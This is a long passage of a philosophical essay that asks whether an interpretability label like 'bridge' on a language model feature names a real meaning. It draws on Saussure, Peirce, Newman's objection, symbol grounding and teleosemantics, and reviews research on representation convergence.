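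The parts do not match one for one either. Saussure's signified is a concept, so it cannot be the living mole that is the molehill's dynamic object. The theories can still be compared by what each requires of a sign. Both count the English word *bridge* as a sign, and for similar reasons, since Saussure relies on the usage of a community and Peirce on a habit of interpretation. Peirce can also count the molehill as an index, although no convention connects it with moles, while Saussure's account of linguistic signs does not cover it. Feature 2,041 resembles the molehill in this respect, because its strength depends on the text the model is processing and not on any agreement about what the feature should stand for.

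## Checking whether relations among a model's states are enough for meaning

Saussure's concept of value suggests a check that anyone with access to a model's states can carry out. The researcher compares the model's state at "bridge" with its states at "tunnel", "river" and "ferry" and looks for an orderly pattern. Such a pattern would be enough for meaning if value were the only requirement, but Saussure's full theory requires more.

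### How words get their positions

According to the distributional hypothesis, words that appear in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Someone who has never met the word "culvert" can learn a good deal about it from "the stream runs through a culvert under the road" and "leaves had blocked the culvert", and would expect "pipe" to appear in similar sentences. In *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) trace the hypothesis to structuralism and read it as a way to measure the differences that Saussure wrote about.

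Word2vec, a method from 2013, predicts neighbouring words instead of counting them as early programs did. It starts each word off with an arbitrary list of numbers. A small neural network then works through a large body of text, using each word's list to predict the words near it and adjusting the numbers to improve the next predictions. "Culvert" and "pipe" have similar neighbours, so similar lists give good predictions for both, and the adjustments bring the two lists closer together without anyone telling the program what a pipe is.

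Word2vec gives each word a single list of numbers, so the two senses of "bridge" share a position. The layers in current models add information from the rest of the sentence, so a position belongs to a word in a particular context.

There are two common ways to measure how close two positions are. One is ordinary distance, from Pythagoras's theorem:

distance(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …]

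The other treats each list as an arrow from the origin and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree about which of two vectors is closer to a third. The distance from (1, 1) to (1, 0) is 1, and the distance from (1, 1) to (4, 4) is about 4.2, so (1, 0) is closer by distance. But (4, 4) is closer by cosine, because it points in the same direction as (1, 1), which gives a cosine of 1, while the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is about 0.7. Stine and Deitrick compare choosing a measure to developing a film, since one exposed film can yield different pictures. Anyone who appeals to the relations among a model's states therefore has to specify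 which relations.

Directions matter as well as distances. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" gives the step from "man" to "king". If nearly the same step leads from "woman" to "queen", then king − man + woman is close to "queen".

The numbers in a model's list for a single word mean nothing by themselves. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that training the same program twice on the same text, starting from different random numbers, produces two quite different lists for "cat". The relations between "cat" and all the other words stay the same.

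### The case that positions capture value

This is very close to what Saussure said about words. His example of *sheep* and *mouton* suggests how a program could pick up a difference in value. In English text, "sheep" should seldom occur near "gravy", because English uses "mutton" and "lamb" for the meat. French *mouton* covers both the animal and the meat, so it should occur near both farm words and kitchen words. Programs trained on the two languages would give *sheep* and *mouton* somewhat different positions, even though both can apply to the same animals.

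Vromen treats a language model's token as Saussure's signifier, since it is an arbitrary code, and the word's position among other words as the signified. Juan Luis Gastaldi traced the ideas behind word vectors back to Saussure in a 2021 article, and Stine and Deitrick refer readers to Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025) for the history of the connection between Saussure and language models.

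In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reach a similar conclusion from philosophy of mind, without relying on Saussure. They defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. For example, postage stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and nobody has considered all the possibilities in advance. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept therefore depends on payment, letters and delivery, and when credit cards changed how people pay, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

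Piantadosi and Hill infer that one has to examine how a model's states relate to each other to tell what they mean, and that nobody can tell this from the model's training data or design. They think a model can learn these relations from text because human concepts produced the text, much as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity produced them. They do not claim that what the model learns fully matches human meaning.

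### The case that models have only signifiers

*Beyond Tokens* (2025) uses Saussure to argue the opposite. It accepts that word vectors capture value but argues that language models work almost entirely with signifiers and have no stable concepts to go with them. In one example, a scene includes a baseball player's bat and a flying bat, and the model is asked what the player gripped. A capable model answers correctly, which the paper attributes to statistical patterns among signifiers, not to separate concepts for the two kinds of bat.

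The example cannot settle the dispute, because a model with two concepts would give the same answer. We also have reason to doubt that these models have only signifiers. The states for "cat" and "kitten" are close together although the words are spelled differently, and the two uses of "bat" produce different states. The differences among states therefore don't just repeat the differences among tokens. A model has both sets of differences and connects them, as Saussure's account of language requires.

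It is harder to say whether the second set consists of concepts. Vromen describes it as a statistical projection of written text and adds that this is the only kind of signified one can attribute to the system. But Saussure's signified is mental. The states have the structural role of signifieds, but anyone who calls them signifieds also has to argue that the model has a mind or that Saussure was wrong to require one.

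Another objection is that human meaning is not purely relational. People can use "recession" correctly alongside "money" and "finance", but they can also recognise a particular recession in a chart of stock prices, as *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) points out. Relations between words do not by themselves connect "recession" with the chart.

### Five words on a grid

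A small example shows how much relations can determine. Put four words at these points on a grid:

- man at (0, 0)
- woman at (2, 0)
- king at (0, 1)
- queen at (2, 1)

The points form a rectangle. Suppose someone erases the words and gives another person the points and a table of the distances between the words. The table shows, for example, that "man" is 2 from "woman" and 1 from "king". That person has to work out which word belongs to each point.

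There are 24 ways to place four words on four points, and four of them fit the table. One is the original arrangement. Another swaps man with woman and king with queen, which flips the rectangle from left to right. A third swaps man with king and woman with queen, which flips it from top to bottom. The last does both, so man changes places with queen and woman with king. The distances between the words are the same in all four arrangements, so measuring them can't show which one is the original.

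A fifth word can remove the ambiguity. Put "beard" at (−1, 0), to the left of "man". This point is off both of the rectangle's axes of symmetry, the vertical line halfway between man and woman and the horizontal line halfway between man and king. The distances are now:

| | man | woman | king | queen | beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| woman | 2 | 0 | 2.24 | 1 | 3 |
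| king | 1 | 2.24 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| queen | 2.24 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.16 |
| beard | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 0 |

With only four words, each word's distances to the others were 1, 2 and 2.24. With five, each word has a different set of distances. Swapping "man" and "woman" would put "beard" 3 away from "man" instead of 1, and the other two swaps fail in the same way. Of the 120 ways to place five words on five points, only the original fits the table.

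Real collections of words have thousands of points and are rarely symmetrical, so the correct pairing should be easier to find for them than for a rectangle. Ramidi and Scharp describe supporting work by Roads and Love, who compared concepts learned from text with concepts learned from images and found that the correct pairing stood out more clearly as the number of concepts grew.

### Whether separately trained models agree

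In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they converge on one shared model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. On this view, a word's relations in a model do not depend on the chance details of one training run. If they did, they would be a poor candidate for the word's value in English.

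Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a strong version of this idea with embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. Lists from different models are normally incompatible. The researchers took a million lists from each of two models, using different passages for each model, and trained a translator called vec2vec to convert between them. During training, a second network learned to distinguish translated lists from genuine ones, while the translator learned to make them harder to distinguish. The training also penalised translations that didn't return to the original list when translated back, or that changed how similar the lists were to each other.

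To test the translator, they translated a list and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine lists came from the same passage. For models built on different underlying networks, it did 82 to 100 percent of the time, but almost never without translation. Some of their other results are less impressive than they look, because three of the models shared the same type of underlying network and their lists matched at least 99 percent of the time without any translation.

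Jha and colleagues also reported the best of several attempts because the training was unstable, so their result may have been luck. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, largely removed that doubt by repeating the main experiment with a much simpler method. Dar sorted each model's lists into 20 clusters and measured how similar the clusters were to each other. A program then searched for the pairing of clusters that made the two tables of similarities agree best, which is the five-word puzzle on a larger scale. From many such pairings, Dar worked out a single linear map between the two models and refined it. The map found the right passage 96 to 100 percent of the time. Computing it took 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. One pair of models often gave poorer results until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30.

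The agreement is weaker on text that differs from the training text. Jha and colleagues trained their translators on questions and answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, translators between different types of network found the right passage only 1 to 60 percent of the time. When one of the two models was CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, the figure ranged from almost zero to 72 percent.

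Evidence for a geometry shared by text and pictures has weakened since 2024. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures give larger models higher scores even if the models have nothing in common. Representing each item with a longer list of numbers produces more chance similarity, and models with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and measuring how high the score could get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The same items still tended to be near each other across models, but the distances between them did not tend to match.

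Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original study had used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In a collection that small, a picture of a car may have another car as its neighbour only because nothing is closer. They took each item's ten nearest neighbours in a picture model and in a language model and measured the share that matched. It was 0.135 for the small collection but only 0.008 among 15 million items. With that many items, the picture model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. Two models trained on text, or two trained on pictures, still shared between 0.35 and 0.62 of their neighbours in the larger collections.

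There is still some agreement between text and picture models. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest one percent of the collection as neighbours, the portion of neighbours the models shared stayed about the same as the collection grew. In other words, both kinds of model put cars with cars but arrange the cars differently. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also looks beyond close neighbours. It joins all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, then compares the links between models. The networks of better models had more links in common, but this trend faded as the comparison required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

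A recent theorem helps explain when agreement should occur. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by treating pairs of inputs as views of the same thing. It shows that two such models, trained on different kinds of data, can learn the same geometry apart from a rotation if their pairs are views of the same states of the world. If the pairs are instead altered copies of one picture, the geometry is specific to pictures.

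These results support the structuralist reading of language models quite well. A word's relations to other words recur across models, at least among those that learn from similar text. But agreement between models does not show that their states refer to anything. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of dragons. The English and Portuguese words for a dragon both lie near the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although there are no dragons for the words or pictures to refer to. They also suggest that models may agree because people on Earth, with similar brains and surroundings, produced all the data.

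### Newman's objection

The person who solved the five-word puzzle had a table with the words already on it. The distances showed which word went with which point, but not what any of the words stood for. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem in response to Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that people can know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it.

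Newman's objection is that any collection with the right number of things can have any structure. Take a spoon, last Tuesday, Mount Everest, the number 7 and Napoleon. Pair them with man, woman, king, queen and beard, in that order. Then define a new relation, "schmistance", by copying the table. The schmistance between the spoon and last Tuesday is 2, because the distance between "man" and "woman" is 2, and so on for the other pairs. In symbols, if f is the pairing and d is the distance, the rule is:

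schmistance(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b)

The five things now have the same structure as the five words. Adding more words doesn't help, because the rule copies their distances too, as long as there is a thing for each word. If we know only the structure, the words could equally stand for the spoon, the Tuesday and the rest. Likewise, a perfect map of how a model's "bridge" state relates to its states for tunnels, rivers and ferries would not by itself show that any of these states is about bridges.

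*Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses a similar problem about numbers. A complete description of the structure of the whole numbers does not settle which objects the numerals refer to. The philosopher Charles Parsons answers that people can settle this only from within their own language, by continuing to use it. On the paper's reading, this answer does not depend on his results about structure, which instead help to show that different people are engaged in the same practice. Similarly, agreement between two models is good evidence that they treat words in the same way, but not evidence of what the words refer to.

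### Restricting which relations count

The obvious response is that schmistance isn't a real relation, because only a rule made up to fit the table connects a spoon with last Tuesday. If only relations that exist independently of the rule count, most of the arbitrary pairings are ruled out. The step from "man" to "king" would have to match something like a difference in rank, and the step from "man" to "woman" a difference in sex.

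This is a good reply to Newman, but it relies on more than structure. Someone has to say which relations are real, and the table of distances doesn't contain that information. Also, the distances are relations between words or states, so a further argument has to link them to relations between people or bridges.

Even real relations may not pick out one set of things. Suppose "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" name four particular people, a royal couple and two of their subjects. The differences in rank and sex fit four people in Denmark as well as four in Spain.

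### Adding an outside anchor

Tying one word to one thing would settle that case. If "king" names the King of Spain, then "queen" names his wife and not the Queen of Denmark. One fixed word is also enough for the rectangle, because it rules out the three of the four arrangements that move every word.

But an anchor alone does not defeat Newman's objection. Someone could tie "king" to the King of Spain and still use another made-up relation to pair the other words with a spoon, last Tuesday and Mount Everest. The anchor fixes what one word refers to, and getting from that word to the others requires real relations.

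Researchers who combine relations with a few known links to the world can often work out further links. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues, who gave a program some known links between words and images. The program then had to match two new words with two new images by comparing their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80 percent of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90 percent with 83. Piantadosi and Hill cite a similar finding by Patel and Pavlick, that language models need only a few examples to align the relations they learned from text with those in the world.

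Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a comparable result in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, where they trained models on artificial languages that shared their deeper rules but not their vocabulary. Sentences and their translations had similar neighbours even when each model had learned only one of the languages. But a single model had to see enough sentences that mixed two languages before it used the same directions for both, so that a probe trained on one would work on the other. These mixed sentences anchor the languages to each other, but not to the world.

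An anchor can be something the speaker has never seen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having had contact with it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that a language model's words could refer in this way too, through the chain of uses that leads back to the thing, though it leaves some doubt about whether a model belongs to the community. The argument applies most directly to the words a model produces. Nobody has used feature 2,041 to talk about bridges, so the feature would need some other kind of causal tie to them.

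### Denying that meaning requires reference

Someone can also accept Newman's point but deny that it matters. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts but not others. People understand "justice" though it has no obvious object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" though no such machine can exist. If meaning consists of relations between concepts, those relations don't need to single out objects.

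The reply works well for "justice", but it gives up the reference to things in the world that many labels seem to imply. A researcher who calls a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" usually means that it has to do with a particular bridge in California. Piantadosi and Hill also say that having the right relationships allows people to work out what a concept refers to. Newman's objection puts that further claim in doubt.

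Even setting reference aside, relations can also leave meaning unsettled. Piantadosi and Hill say that the symbol AND means "and" only if it interacts correctly with TRUE and FALSE, giving TRUE when both inputs are TRUE and FALSE otherwise. But if TRUE meant false and FALSE meant true, the same symbol would give "false" only when both inputs were false, which is how "or" behaves. If OR then meant "and", every relation among the symbols would stay the same. The system has a symmetry, so something else, such as a practice of asserting what is true, has to settle which symbol means what.

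### Which reply Saussure can give

Within his own theory, Saussure can reply only that meaning doesn't require reference. His signs don't include things such as trees and bridges, so nothing in the theory ties signs to the world. He could count only the relations that speakers notice, but these would tie signs to speakers' concepts rather than to the things themselves.

Dropping reference doesn't completely free Saussure from Newman's objection, which also applies to concepts. Five other concepts could have the same relations as man, woman, king, queen and beard. Saussure would answer that the community's usage decides which concept goes with which sound. Someone who accepts his account of value but leaves out the community cannot give this answer.

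Feature 2,041's relations to other features could show that it has a stable place in the model, and perhaps that another model has a counterpart. To show that the feature refers to bridges, a researcher has to find something outside those relations that ties it to bridges.

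## Checking what ties a state to one thing in the world

In Peirce's theory, a sign must have an object, and feature 2,041 has at least three candidates: bridges, the word "bridge", and the sort of passage in which bridges come up. These nearly always occur together in the training data of a text-only model.

The word "bridge" is the easiest candidate to test. A researcher can give the model one passage that describes a bridge without naming it ("lorries crossed the strait on a steel deck hung from two towers") and another that uses the word for something else ("the dentist fitted a bridge where two molars had been"). Suppose the feature has a strength of 7.5 on the first passage and 3.1 on the second. The first result counts against the feature being tied to the word, because the word doesn't appear in that passage. It doesn't show whether the feature is tied to bridges or to bridge-like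 text, because the passage describes a bridge in bridge-like text.

The dentist's sentence, like the harbour tunnel, raises the question of whether the feature's response is a mistake. It is if the feature stands only for structures that carry traffic, but not if it also stands for dental bridges. A theory of reference has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise everything that activates a state is part of what the state stands for, and the state is never about one thing in particular. Peirce allowed for them with his concept of the dynamic object, which in the case of the tank is the actual level, even when a faulty gauge shows it wrongly.

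The feature goes wrong only if it responds as though a traffic bridge had come up when none has. The bridge itself does not have to be present, since a person lying in bed can think about the Forth Bridge without error, and no bridge is present when a model processes text.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up one unknown word only leads to more unknown words. He was building on Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to answer Chinese messages so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying. The messages mean something to those people, and Harnad asked how symbols could have a meaning of their own, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings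 in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

Harnad's solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, was to ground a basic set of symbols in sensory representations and produce the rest by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies the idea to real dictionaries. Their definitions are circular, so a reader has to learn some words another way first. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, puts the minimum at around 1,000 words.

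In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to systems that learn from statistics. They imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus has not learned what the messages mean, because it has never connected "coconut" with coconuts or with what a speaker intends to communicate.

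They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. But Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models already often gave plausible answers to such questions, so they consider an octopus whose answers never give it away. Its messages still seem to mean something only to the castaways, so fluency does not remove the difficulty.

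The octopus story leaves out how the signals came about. The castaways telegraphed about coconuts because there were coconuts on the islands, so the patterns the octopus learned already depended on coconuts. To decide whether that dependence is enough for reference, we need to examine the tie between the patterns and coconuts rather than rely on intuitions about the octopus.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding problem for a model's lists of numbers the vector grounding problem. They object that Harnad's solution, linking a word to a sensory image inside the same system, only links one representation to another. Harnad replied in 2023 that he had meant the ability to recognise and handle the things themselves, so "apple" is grounded for people who can pick out apples. This answers the objection, but something still has to determine whether a person has picked out an apple correctly.

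### Resemblance

A state could stand for bridges by resembling them, which is how Peirce's icons stand for their objects. The resemblance would lie in how the model's states are arranged. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study that estimated the coordinates of cities from language models' states. The estimates were better than chance, and larger models gave better ones. Patel and Pavlick found that a few examples are enough for colours too. Given the numerical codes for some colours, GPT-3, a model from 2020, did well at giving the codes for others.

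Such findings show that text preserves much of the world's structure. They do not show what the states refer to, because, as Newman pointed out, too many things can match the same structure. Resemblance alone also cannot explain how a state could misrepresent something. A street plan of Leeds with several streets in the wrong place may perfectly match some other possible town. If resemblance alone decided what the plan stood for, it would be an accurate plan of that town rather than a rendering of Leeds with mistakes in it.

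Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and think that resemblance can help only once something else anchors the states to the world.

### Causal connection

Smoke is an index of fire because fire causes it. Feature 2,041 also has causes. How strongly it activates depends on the text, which depends on its writer, and many writers have crossed, built or read about bridges.

This chain includes steel and stone, the writer's beliefs and the printed letters, and nothing in it singles out the steel and stone as what the feature refers to. Causal information also cannot be mistaken. When a theatre's fog machine sets off a fire scare, the error is in how the audience interprets the fog. If viaducts and dental work both activate the feature, it carries the information that one or the other has come up, so its response to the dentist's sentence is as accurate as any other. Coelho Mollo and Millière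 regard this as a main reason why causal information cannot amount to reference, even when a system uses it.

Critics of language models more often object that the chain connecting a model to the world runs through other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people know of enriched uranium only through others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium, much as people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy. On this view, a language model is one more link in the chain.

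Harnad disagrees. People blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people, but he argues that they do so by relating what they hear to words grounded in their own experience. Language can ground new words only if some words are already grounded directly, and a model trained only on text has none. The uranium example can't refute him, because everyone who talks about uranium has grounded other words directly, by handling things like spoons and stones.

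### Reference through a community

The people who first used the English word "bridge" are long dead, but their usage still ties the word to bridges. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen use such ties to argue that a language model's words may refer. They compare ants whose tracks in sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a logic student who sends the same sentence in a text message. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it contained the same mistake.

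Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but his message is still a false claim about Peano rather than a true one about Gödel. This is because people used the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached the sentence Luke read. The ants' pattern has no such history and isn't about anyone.

This account handles mistakes well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of someone who cannot tell elms from beeches. If this person points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, because "beech" still refers to beeches when they say it. What the word refers to depends on how the community has used it and on experts who can tell the trees apart.

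A language model's training text has the same kind of history as the sentence Luke read, so on this account, learning only from text does not rule out reference. Whether the model belongs to the community whose words it produces is still an open question.

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam held that speakers need certain intentions to refer to something, such as intending to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this requirement cannot be very demanding, because children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. An implicit intention might be enough. They leave open whether a language model can have one, and the comparison with children does little to settle the question, since children plainly intend many other things.

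Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connected to his brain. Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and they expect most people to accept that his words refer to things outside. If they do refer, Harnad is wrong to require direct contact with some of the things words stand for. But people may be responding to Izzy's human brain and his desire to leave the chamber rather than to the history of his words.

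The argument may succeed for words, but people don't use feature 2,041 to talk about bridges. The feature makes the model more likely to output "bridge", but that isn't enough to give it the word's reference. Features for card games and for words that rhyme with "fridge" could have the same effect, and they would then refer to bridges too.

### A function fixed by training

Teleosemantic theories explain representation in the same way we explain the function of a heart. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's function, not thumping. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even if nobody notices. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of brain cells that respond to edges in what an animal sees. Evolution preserved these cells because detecting edges was useful, so a cell that fires when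 there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must have suitable causal and informational links to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. This selection can happen through learning instead of evolution.

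A language model is first trained to predict text. In a ghost story about a bridge that appears only at midnight, the model predicts well by following the story, and facts about real bridges may not help. This training therefore gives at least as much reason to think the feature's object is text about bridges as to think it is bridges themselves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to a question and people rank them by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores serve as rewards for the first. If the question is how long the Humber Bridge is, the bridge's actual length determines which answer is true.

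Suppose feature 2,041 survives this training because it carries information about traffic bridges that helps the model give true answers. It then has the function of carrying that information. We could not conclude from resemblance or causation that its response to the dentist's sentence is a mistake, but we can from its function, because responses like that one did nothing to preserve the feature.

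To show that this history is the real one, the researcher would have to follow the feature through fine-tuning and find out whether it survived because it helped produce true answers about traffic bridges. If it also helped with questions about dentistry, its function might cover dental bridges too. If it would have survived whether or not the answers were true, fine-tuning gives no reason to say that it refers to bridges.

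Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that, in areas with strict rules, predicting text can be enough to tie a model's states to particular things. One model learned the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without pictures of the board, and developed states that track the pieces. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, so tracking them is an efficient way to predict the next move, whereas writing about bridges has no such rules.

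Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that teleosemantic theories became credible as accounts of animals, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Fine-tuning selects for adequate language, and the people who rate the answers supply the connection with the world. Suppose the raters all believe that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1934. The model is rewarded for answering "1932". Its states may then have the function of tracking what raters approve of rather than when the bridge opened.

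Coelho Mollo and Millière partly answer this by distinguishing how a state came to have meaning from whether it has any without an interpreter. A pupil depends on a teacher's corrections, some of them wrong, but the pupil's beliefs about a bridge are still about the bridge, even when the teacher isn't there to interpret them. Likewise, a model's dependence on raters does not make its states meaningful only to raters. Whether the states' function concerns bridges or the raters' approval is still open. That depends on how carefully the raters check facts, and on whether the model got more reward for tracking the facts than for tracking the raters' mistakes.

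Cojocariu also concludes that no linguistic test can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently strong command of language. This is a good reason not to settle the matter by interviewing the model, but a weaker objection to the teleosemantic account, which depends on a state's history and effects. Researchers can examine those without asking the model anything.

The account may also be too broad. Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their view in a 2026 blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which has the same title as their paper. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, comments below it that engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. A defender can accept that such controllers represent things, as Chalmers does for thermostats, because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that representing something requires understanding it. Accepting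 this makes a claim of reference easier to establish but less impressive.

According to the post itself, labels face a further difficulty because training may select states that track real features of the world but match no human concept. Feature 2,041 might track places where a single closure would stop traffic, which include most bridges, some tunnels and a few mountain passes. It would then refer to something in the world, but "bridge" would be the wrong name for it.

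### Images, sensors, tools and feedback

Many current models process pictures as well as text. Pictures help to rule out the word "bridge" as a feature's object, since a photograph of a bridge need not contain any writing. But they also introduce another candidate, bridge-like patterns of pixels. CLIP, the image and text model mentioned earlier, learned to match pictures with the captions that came with them. A photograph of a painted bridge on a stage and its caption, "the bridge in act two", count as a correct match even though there is no real bridge. Because success in training depends only on which caption came with which picture, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP's states do not acquire the function of tracking things in the world.

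Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point with an imaginary device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained on these recordings to predict the next few seconds would have far more information about the world than a language model has, including how a bridge looks and how it feels to walk across one. But they think it would differ from a language model only in degree, because it would still be predicting recordings of other people's lives.

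A body does not automatically help either. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, had sensors and motors, but Nunes and Antunes point out in *Machines of Meaning* (2024) that its programmers had worked out by hand how its symbols were linked to the world. In the SayCan project of 2022, a language model split requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures did not change the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the robot's body grounded the model's states.

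This changes when the results of actions shape the training. In a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues, an agent in a virtual room looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". The researchers then moved the objects around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it did. An agent that confused a dax with something else would get no reward, and nobody had to judge a sentence to determine that.

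In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière see the same connection in recent robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models learn from combinations of images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of its actions. At least some of their internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that work. This largely answers Cojocariu's objection, because a robot that drops an apple has failed whatever a rater thinks. People still choose the tasks, however. Harnad, who denied in 2023 that any purely verbal system could ground its words, allowed that an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if its abilities came close to the full human range.

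Feedback from the world can still leave it unclear which thing a state stands for. *Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) discusses an agent that predicts how long it will take to bump into a wall if it keeps walking. The agent adjusts its prediction after every step using its sensor readings, without a human rater. But each prediction blends all the agent's past experience of similar situations, so the agent cannot tell from the prediction alone whether this is the wall it hit ten steps ago or a different one. Drawing on Peirce, Kearney and Oxton suggest that an agent would have to relate many predictions to one another before it could represent an object. This limit applies to isolated predictions, and a system that also keeps a map could avoid it. To label a state "Golden Gate Bridge", though, a researcher needs evidence that it is tied to that particular bridge and not just to large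 red suspension bridges in general.

Tools also connect a model to the world. A model that can search the internet or query a traffic sensor can find out whether a bridge is open this morning. The result reaches the model as more input and gives the model's answer an up-to-date causal link to the bridge. But the result does not change the function of feature 2,041 unless training also depends on whether the model used such results successfully.

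If training does depend on this, the tie may no longer belong to the feature alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the representation in such a system belongs to the language model, to a planning component, or to the model, memory and tools together over time. A researcher who examines only the language model's states could then find a feature that responds to bridges but miss the sensor that connects it to a particular bridge.

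## Checking whether researchers discover a state's meaning or assign it

Even if something ties feature 2,041 to bridges, a person chose the word "bridge" for it, but that alone does not mean the person invented its meaning. A river exists before a geographer names it. The stars of Orion, however, lie at very different distances from Earth and form a hunter only for people who see them from here and connect them. The label on feature 2,041 could be like the name of a river or the name of a constellation.

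Some philosophers argue that any machine's circuits have voltages but no computational states until an observer interprets the voltages, much as stars form no constellation until someone groups them. If these philosophers are right, researchers assign a model's computational states rather than discover them.

### Whether a rock can run a program

In 1988, Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program made up of a list of states and rules for which state comes next. One of the simplest takes no input and alternates between two states, A and B.

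Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. Call all the conditions it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. Then define two broader states:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

If a counts as A and b counts as B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the program requires. The same method works for any other program without input, since one can group the minutes to fit the program. Newman's objection used this method to construct "schmistance".

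In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern among its moving molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, but his main point was that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. People might find a boulder shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Searle held that computational states, likewise, "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics".

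### Getting the other possibilities right

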